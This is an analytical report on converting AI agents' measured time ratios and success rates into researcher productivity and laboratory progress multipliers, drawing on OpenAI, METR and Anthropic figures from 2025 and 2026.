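*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of costs. It tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The human or AI being tested describes an experiment, and a separate agent (always Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code. Each of the eight new tasks has a budget of 40 GPU-hours. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt by any of 24 experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

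Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the experts with 2.3 times less GPU time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, including the GPU and all the agents. An average expert attempt cost about 32 times as much, $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour. The baseline is the best of about three expert attempts per task, so it cost around $27,000 per task. When an agent beats people for so much less money, there is no crossover within the budget tested, and METR's measure is undefined.

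Even Opus 4.8 came close to the experts on these tasks, with 0.84 times their efficiency, for about $190 a run in model costs. The same model fell behind people on the speedrun after $3,300, probably because the TasteVal tasks were new and it could find many improvements, while the speedrun's contributors had been optimizing the same program for almost two years. The experts also had to design their experiments without AI help.

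The tasks also suit agents because scoring is quick and reliable. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores from four tasks, so the models had to work out their own measure of progress. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, but the experts had worked with the scores and the drop was not statistically significant. The $282 also excludes the work of preparing a task, which took about 30 hours on average. At the experts' hourly rate, that work would cost nearly $3,600, more than the cost of 12 runs of Opus 5.5.

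Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do much better with as much money as the experts. They tried a version of this by making Opus 5 think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. They also found that a small software change cut the cost of running the model that designs the experiments about fivefold without affecting its results, so today's prices may fall a lot.

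Total spending on agents can be high even when each run is cheap. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An eight-hour day at METR's $150 an hour costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents cost about twice as much as the researcher. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but the comparison shows how much agent work people start once each run is cheap.

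## Turning a time ratio into a workplace multiplier

Whether agents make researchers more productive depends on how much of the researchers' own time they replace. To convert a time ratio into a workplace multiplier, we also need to know what share of a researcher's week goes to tasks like the one timed, how often the agent fails at them, how long the researcher spends instructing the agent and checking its work, and what the researcher does with the hours saved. Of these, timed comparisons measure only the failure rate, and only for the tasks they test.

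### How much of the week goes faster

Let $f$ be the share of a researcher's hours that AI speeds up, and $s$ the number of times faster that part goes. A week's work then takes $1 - f + f/s$ of the time it used to take, so the researcher gets through it

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

times as fast. With half the hours at tenfold speed, the multiplier is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8.

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster |
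|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 |

If AI speeds up the tasks that fill half the week, raising that speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold adds little to the overall multiplier, because the other half takes as long as before. The multiplier cannot exceed $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of the week originally spent on the tasks AI speeds up, so the limit is 2 when $f$ is one half.

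The work that AI doesn't speed up also takes up a larger share of the total time. In the tenfold case, forty hours of work now take 22, and 20 of those go to tasks that AI leaves unchanged. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Benchmarks are a poor guide to $f$. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that the tasks behind METR's time horizon leave out work such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear standard of success. OpenAI has sorted what its agents produce using Epoch AI's classification of research work, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analyzing, to communicating results. Agents produced more text in every category in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. This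 is the closest OpenAI comes to publishing $f$, and it measures the agents' text, not the researchers' hours. The two can differ greatly, because an agent can write thousands of lines of code for a job that used to take up an hour of someone's week.

### When the agent fails

The speedup on a delegated task depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task would take the researcher $T$ hours by hand. The researcher spends $c$ hours on instructions and checking, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure the researcher does the whole task by hand. On average this takes $c + (1-p)T$ hours, so the task goes

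$$\frac{T}{c + (1-p)T}$$

times as fast.

OpenAI estimates $p$ for its researchers' own tasks. The table uses the midpoint of each range of task lengths as $T$. The values of $c$, 15 minutes for the shorter tasks and 30 minutes for the longer ones, are assumptions.

| Length of task by hand | Month in 2026 | Success rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | March | 23% | 1.2 |
| 2–4 hours | October | 46% | 1.6 |
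| 4–8 hours | March | 13% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | October | 35% | 1.4 |

If instructions and checking took an hour on a three-hour task, the October speedup would be only 1.1, and in March the researcher would have been better off without the agent. If they took no time, the October speedup would be 1.9.

The agent's hours don't appear in the formula, which assumes that the researcher does other work while the agent runs. If the researcher waits instead, the task takes another $T/r$ hours, where $r$ is the time ratio. On the three-hour task in October, a time ratio of 5 gives a speedup of 1.2, a ratio of 10 gives 1.4, and a ratio of 20 gives 1.5. Even an agent that finished instantly would give only 1.6. Halving the agent's failures would raise that 1.6 to 2.8. So once an agent is several times faster than a person, making it more reliable helps much more than making it faster.

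Agents are more reliable on short tasks, but instructions take up a larger share of the time on those tasks. Naam estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate on real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. With five minutes of instructions and checking, a 16-minute task goes about twice as fast. With ten minutes it goes 1.2 times as fast, and with 13 the researcher saves no time.

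### What OpenAI counts as a success

OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier that judges how researchers' sessions with agents ended, not from a test with known answers. OpenAI said in September that it had left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If the classifier can't judge 20 of 100 sessions and the agent succeeds in 46% of the other 80, there are about 37 successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The estimated task lengths may also be off. If a task in the 2–4 hour range would have taken its researcher an hour and a half, the speedup drops from 1.6 to 1.4.

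For the November figures, OpenAI updated its method and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of those tasks may still have taken up people's time later, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. Such mistakes can go unnoticed until after publication. OpenAI published a large set of mathematics results from an internal model on October 6, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

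OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and success rates vary greatly by kind of work. The rates below cover August 1 to October 18. Those for technical questions and building training and evaluation environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The speedups assume that instructing the agent and checking its work take a twelfth of the task's length, or 15 minutes for a three-hour task.

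| Kind of work | Success rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.4 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.8 |
| Communication | 69% | 2.5 |
| Analysis | 58% | 2.0 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 1.5 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.4 |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | 1.3 |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | 1.2 |

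With a spread this wide, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If a tenth of the delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are code for serving models, the average is 30%. If researchers learn to delegate more monitoring, until it makes up half of the tasks, the average rises to 52%. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

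The two formulas can be combined by using the speedup on delegated tasks as $s$. If a researcher delegates half of the week's work and that half goes 1.6 times as fast, the whole week goes 1.2 times as fast.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Both formulas assume that the researcher does the same tasks as before, only sooner. In practice people do more of what has become cheap, and METR (2026) uses three measures of productivity gain, or uplift, to allow for this:

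- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times longer the tasks of a typical day before AI take by hand than with AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the tasks of a typical day now that people have AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how much more the day's output is worth when people can choose their tasks afresh.

In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the pull request to one hour and doesn't help with documents. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending half of an eight-hour day on each, with or without AI.

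Before AI, a day's work is 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests. With AI, it is 4 of each. The pre-AI day's output would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/4.8, or 1.67. The AI day's output would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, so the uplift on new tasks is 3. The value of the day's output rises from 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 2.24.

The uplift on old tasks is what the formula for $f$ and $s$ gives, with $f$ equal to the share of hours before AI. If the engineer always splits the day in half, the three measures are:

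| Speedup on half of the work | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5× | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10× | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |

So the 1.8 from the tenfold case can be too low. If METR's square-root rule describes what the work is worth, an engineer who shifts effort toward the tasks that AI speeds up may produce 3.2 times as much value. Estimating how long today's tasks would take without AI gives 5.5, which is too high.

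The order of the three measures holds only if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. METR cautions that the order can reverse when people misjudge the speedup or use agents partly to learn how to use them.

The gap between the speedup on new tasks and the gain in value is largest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give a personal example in *Formal Uplift*. One of them began building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could write a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that it was worth little to him compared with the effort.

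The same thing can happen in research. Suppose a researcher has an agent build four interactive charts a week, each of which would take 20 hours by hand. The researcher spends one hour on all four and works the other 39 hours as before. By hand, the week's output would take 119 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is about 3. If each chart is worth half an hour of ordinary work, the week is worth 41 ordinary hours, and the uplift in value is 1.025. The uplift in value would be the same if the time ratio on the charts were 100.

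METR finds a related problem in a published estimate of Claude's effect on productivity across the economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from the requests that people chose to give Claude. Claude may make translating a paragraph five times as fast without speeding up the rest of a translator's work as much. Using a benchmark's time ratio on one kernel to estimate the speedup for all the low-level programming at a laboratory has the same problem.

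### Helping agents and running many at once

The multiplier may be larger than the failure formula implies, because the formula assumes that the researcher spends the full length of every task the agent doesn't finish alone. An agent that gets stuck may need only a hint. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's method has changed since then, but the figure gives an idea of the possible effect. If agents finish 35% of six-hour tasks alone and another 35% with an hour of help, and the researcher redoes the remaining 30%, the average task takes 2.65 hours of the researcher's time, including half an hour for instructions and checking. That raises the speedup from 1.4 to 2.3.

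People and agents working together can also do things that neither would have done alone. One OpenAI researcher said that one of his ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Agents also save some of the time researchers spend waiting for help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. A task-by-task comparison doesn't include the time a researcher gains by no longer waiting a day for an answer.

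The multiplier can be higher if researchers drop the tasks that agents fail instead of redoing them. A researcher who spends $c$ hours on each attempt then spends an average of $c/p$ hours per success, and gets $pT/c$ hours of work done per hour of attention. With the October figures and the same assumed $c$, the multiplier is 5.5 for three-hour tasks and 4.2 for six-hour tasks, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 when the researcher redoes every failure.

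Running agents in parallel makes this possible. A researcher who needs 15 minutes to brief and check each task can handle 32 in an eight-hour day, but only if dozens run side by side or overnight. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, eleven times as much as in May. That is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and over 10% had at least 16.

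The Rundown AI points out that runtime measures activity and is, by itself, little evidence of the quality of the output. The 5.5 figure also requires 32 separate tasks a day that are all worth doing. Researchers normally do their most valuable tasks first, so the extra tasks are likely to be worth less, and some will be Cadillac tasks.

Giving the same task to several agents helps less than their success rate suggests, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's. If failures were independent, four attempts at a 46% success rate would produce at least one success 91% of the time. The researcher also has to work out which attempt succeeded. In the apple-picking model, too, a second agent of the same kind finds nothing new.

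Output figures give some support to the optimistic side. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarize an argument by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, that on standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone more than double an Anthropic researcher's productivity. On assumptions like those of METR's square-root example, an eightfold rise in code doubles the value of researchers' work if coding took up a third of their time before AI and still does. The gain is smaller if much of the added code is for tools that nobody would have written by hand.

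### Computing power and the choice of what to try

More productive researchers speed up a laboratory's progress only if the laboratory can use their extra work, and much of that work is experiments that need GPUs. Suppose a laboratory has enough GPUs for 100 experiments a month and its researchers used to prepare 80. If agents make the researchers 1.6 times as productive, they prepare 128, but the laboratory can run only 100, which is 1.25 times as many as before.

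OpenAI's data suggest that its computing power is in constant demand. In August it restricted work on its newest class of models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to that class fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work it analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs, so total use hardly changed. Researchers had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if they have more ideas than GPUs. OpenAI also says that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, but it had added a lot of computing power, so agents alone can't explain the record.

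When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. They seem to value a given share of computing power more than the same share of headcount.

Computing power limits progress less if agents help a laboratory use it better, for example by stopping a faulty training run early or choosing more informative experiments. On the TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with less than half the GPU time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas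 and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Progress also depends on which experiments researchers choose. If they run their most promising ideas first, additional experiments succeed less often. For example, a team that runs ten experiments a month, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect one success. If agents let it run six more, each with a 4% chance, it can expect 1.24 successes, so 60% more experiments produce 24% more successes.

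For now, people at OpenAI choose most of the experiments. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Some interviewees said agents lack research taste and complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. But one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. If agents became good at choosing experiments, the extra ones would succeed more often and the same GPUs would produce more progress.

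The same 46% success rate can support very different progress multipliers, depending on the assumptions. In both columns below, researchers delegate half of their work in three-hour tasks, each with 15 minutes of instructions and checking. Both columns also assume that growth in computing power and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, and that only the work on algorithms speeds up.

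| Step | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks | 1.6, redoing every failure | 5.5, dropping failures |
| The whole week | 1.2, with the same tasks as before | 2.3, with time shifted to cheaper work |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.1, as the square root of output because GPUs are scarce | 2.3, in proportion to output |
| Overall progress | 1.05 | 1.7 |

Neither column uses the time ratio, because both assume that researchers do something useful while the agents run. Under the cautious assumptions, the progress multiplier is 1.05. Changing one assumption at a time raises it to 1.15 when failures are dropped instead of redone, 1.12 when the limit on computing power is removed, and 1.06 when researchers can shift their time.

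## What has been measured at work

The cautious and optimistic calculations both use a 46% success rate but give progress multipliers of 1.05 and 1.7. Published figures from real work vary even more. In a 2025 randomized trial, AI slowed experienced developers to 0.84 times their speed without it. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. These studies involved different AI models and defined speedup differently.

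### Developers working with and without AI

In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on large, established software projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average. They listed 246 jobs they would have done anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, of around two hours each. METR randomly decided for each job whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own times, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

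Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is a workplace multiplier of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists at 39% and machine learning researchers at 38%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on benchmarks at the time, but those benchmarks compared it with people new to the code, and these developers knew their code thoroughly. They also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent part of their time reading and cleaning up its output.

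Because the trial randomly assigned which jobs developers did with AI, it is strong evidence about those developers but much weaker evidence about anyone else. It included only sixteen people, over half of whom had never used Cursor before. Writing a short experiment script from scratch also involves understanding less code and meeting fewer standards than changing a mature project. The tools have also changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents in 2025–2026 that could write and edit whole files, followed by today's agents, which run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. METR's trial took place at the start of that shift.

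METR therefore began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the new data as part of an effort to better assess the acceleration of AI research. METR announced the same month that it would change the design of the experiment.

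Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Randomization can't correct for the missing developers and tasks, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

A study can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back jobs that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. All ten take 20 hours by hand and 16 with AI, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four jobs that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, a saving of about 7%.

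Timing a job had also become difficult, because a developer who has three agents working on three jobs can't easily say how many hours each job took. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

METR's later pilot avoided some of these problems by comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. METR also set the task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks on which AI helps most. The pilot found a speedup of 1.8 over Opus 4.6, but the speedup over working without AI is unknown because nobody has measured how much Opus 4.6 helps on that task.

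### Code that passes its tests and code that people accept

A benchmark usually counts a task as done when the code passes its tests. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, published in August 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the code by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes. Code that passed the tests still needed 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

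These figures help explain how developers could lose time with a capable model. Suppose a job takes 75 minutes by hand. If the agent's code passes the tests, the developer spends 25 minutes repairing it and saves 50, but saves nothing if it fails. With a 38% pass rate, the average saving is 19 minutes per job. If the developer also spends 30 minutes on each job writing instructions and reading the agent's output, the average job takes 86 minutes, 15% longer than by hand. The developers in the trial worked with AI more interactively than this, so the calculation shows only that a slowdown of that size is plausible.

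In March 2026, METR tested on more projects whether code that passes tests is usable. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pieces of code written by AI agents, and METR found that they would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests.

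Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them human-written code that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of it, and METR adjusted the agents' results upward to allow for this. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to respond. Many of the rejected pieces might have needed only one more round. The agents were models from 2024 and 2025.

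Unusable results reduce the speedup most when a researcher has to redo the work. OpenAI estimates that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which gave a speedup of 1.6 on a three-hour task. If half of those finished results were unusable and the researcher redid them, the speedup would fall to 1.2. If the researcher could repair each one in an hour, it would fall to 1.4. OpenAI's classifier doesn't rely on tests alone, so its success rate may already exclude some unusable work.

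Long research projects also require more than working code, which can still lead to a paper that shouldn't be published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but researchers rejected their answers. The result was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

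If engineering takes up 60% of such a project and the agents' engineering is sound, a researcher who hands over the engineering and keeps the judgment could finish 2.5 times as fast. But the agents' engineering served ideas and conclusions that the authors didn't accept, so some of it would have been useless to them. Two projects are too few to estimate how much. They do show why the success rate in the conversion must count only work that its owner would use, and why that rate can be near zero for a whole project even when the agent completes most of the steps.

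### What people say about their own speed

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and cover all of a person's work. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff have given much higher figures. They estimated about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview, and in October 2026 those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, which implies an earlier figure of about 6.

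METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

The October polls were informal votes on Slack, the company's messaging system, and METR called them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

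Participants in the developer trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when the true figure was 0.84, an overstatement of about half. If a reported speedup of 12 were overstated by the same proportion, the true speedup would be about 8. But there is no evidence that the error stays the same size, and it could be larger for people who haven't worked without AI for months and so have no recent experience to compare with.

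Respondents can also mean different things by "12 times as productive". In METR's example of an engineer who spends half the day on work that AI speeds up, suppose that the speedup on this half is 23-fold. The engineer's current output would take 12 times as long by hand. It is worth 4.8 times as much as the engineer's output before AI, and the tasks of a typical day before AI go only 1.9 times as fast. An engineer who estimates how long this week's output would take by hand would therefore answer 12, while one who estimates its value would answer 4.8. This may partly explain why METR's survey, which asked about value, produced lower numbers, though its respondents also came from outside Anthropic and didn't have Anthropic's unreleased models.

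Counts of output are less subjective but need similar interpretation. Kwa inferred a large productivity gain from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. He says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

Readers of his post discussed a limiting case in which coding took half of the working week before AI, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even if coding became instant, people could at most double their output of code. An eightfold increase is impossible under these assumptions, so either the other work doesn't limit output so strictly or people are writing a lot of code that needs little thought. As an example of the second possibility, one reader suggested that a team can test more product ideas because code takes less effort to write, but still find good ones about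 as often as before.

### How fast one laboratory's models improve

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, measures progress directly, so it doesn't depend on how people describe their own work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing power, staffing and AI use.

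The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR's figure of 1.9 means that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before.

Press reports give different ranges because METR published two. The index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Also using non-public evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

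Much of the finding depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Three newer internal models, which The Indian Express says finished training between July and October, make that harder to argue. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

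The philosopher Toby Ord still infers a smaller speedup from the scores. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. If 7.5 of the 28.5 points in the example came from the jump, the remaining 21 would be 1.4 times the old rate, which matches Ord's estimate. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully rule out Ord's explanation, because computing power can grow steadily over several years and still reach the models in large steps.

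METR's estimates also vary with other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, although Rodriguez says that almost every version came out around 2. Including the models of all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the recent gain is catching up, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rodriguez says that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

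The index also covers only tasks that a computer can grade easily. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, lists this among the reasons that the estimate may be too high, along with causes other than AI and the possibility that Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow. METR also lists reasons that it may be too low, including evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. Mathematics may be an example. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in models' mathematics scores, even though AI is now helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

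The share of the speedup that AI caused matters as much to a progress multiplier as the size of the speedup. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The public evidence that AI caused the speedup is mostly circumstantial. The change came at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Anthropic's researchers credit AI with speeding up their areas. One told METR that the team was finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude". Staff said the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

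If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the progress multiplier from AI alone is about 1.7. This is approximate because the effects of the different causes may not add up.

Outsiders can't check METR's strongest evidence, which was redacted from its report of about 100 pages. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Rodriguez, points out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. The redactions give outsiders reason to be less confident in the estimate, but not to think it is too high. METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since it took no payment from Anthropic and some of its staff had expected to find less acceleration. Bot Mutiny does report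 one conflict of interest, which METR disclosed. A team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's account has moved closer to METR's. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of 2. METR, which also saw a private version of that report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Using the company's private figures, METR estimated a factor of 1.97. After METR's report came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat reported that he defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others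 a roadmap for going faster. He also promised the company's analysis within weeks.

### How twelvefold and twofold can both be right

A laboratory whose researchers work many times as fast can still make progress only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling in progress and works back to how much faster the researchers are working. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

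In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, so work on algorithms has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to go 2 to 3 times as fast. Progress in algorithms depends on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor if computing power for experiments doesn't change. Doubling it then takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

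We can run the same calculation forward. If $m$ is how many times as productive researchers are, the progress multiplier is

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{m}}{2}$$

The table applies it to the figures that people have reported.

| Who reported it | Reported gain | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lower median | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| METR's survey, higher median | 2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.5 |
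| Anthropic staff, Mythos 5 | about 6 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, newest internal model | about 12 | 2.2 |

A twelvefold gain for each researcher gives a progress multiplier of 2.2, which is close to METR's estimate for the laboratory. If people who answered 12 meant that their output would take 12 times as long by hand, and its value rose only 4.8-fold, the multiplier would be 1.6. That also fits METR's range, so we can't use the laboratory's progress to determine which interpretation is right.

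Cotra adds a correction for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but headcount is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. She thinks that after several months of faster progress, the gain in labor needed today might be around tenfold, though she is very uncertain. She notes that this is close to the staff's own figure of 12.

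The agreement is weaker support for the polls than it looks, because a small difference in the rate of progress implies a large difference in researcher productivity. With the formula above and no correction for harder ideas, a progress multiplier of 1.4 requires researchers to be 3.2 times as productive, a multiplier of 1.9 requires 7.8 times, and 2.8 requires 21 times. Almost any answer the staff might have given would have fallen between 3.2 and 21. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the 7.8 drops to about 6.

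The dates don't quite match either, because the index measures a whole year of progress, and for most of that year the staff used weaker models and reported smaller gains. If their answers were accurate, AI's effect over the whole year should have been smaller than the 2.2 in the last row. METR's own estimate of the pace in October has a range wide enough to allow for this.

The square root matters more than any other assumption here. Even a twelvefold gain would leave the pace unchanged if computing power for experiments limited progress so much that extra labor added nothing, whereas a threefold gain would be enough to double the pace if only labor mattered. METR found no such bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to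 speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, now says he was seriously wrong.

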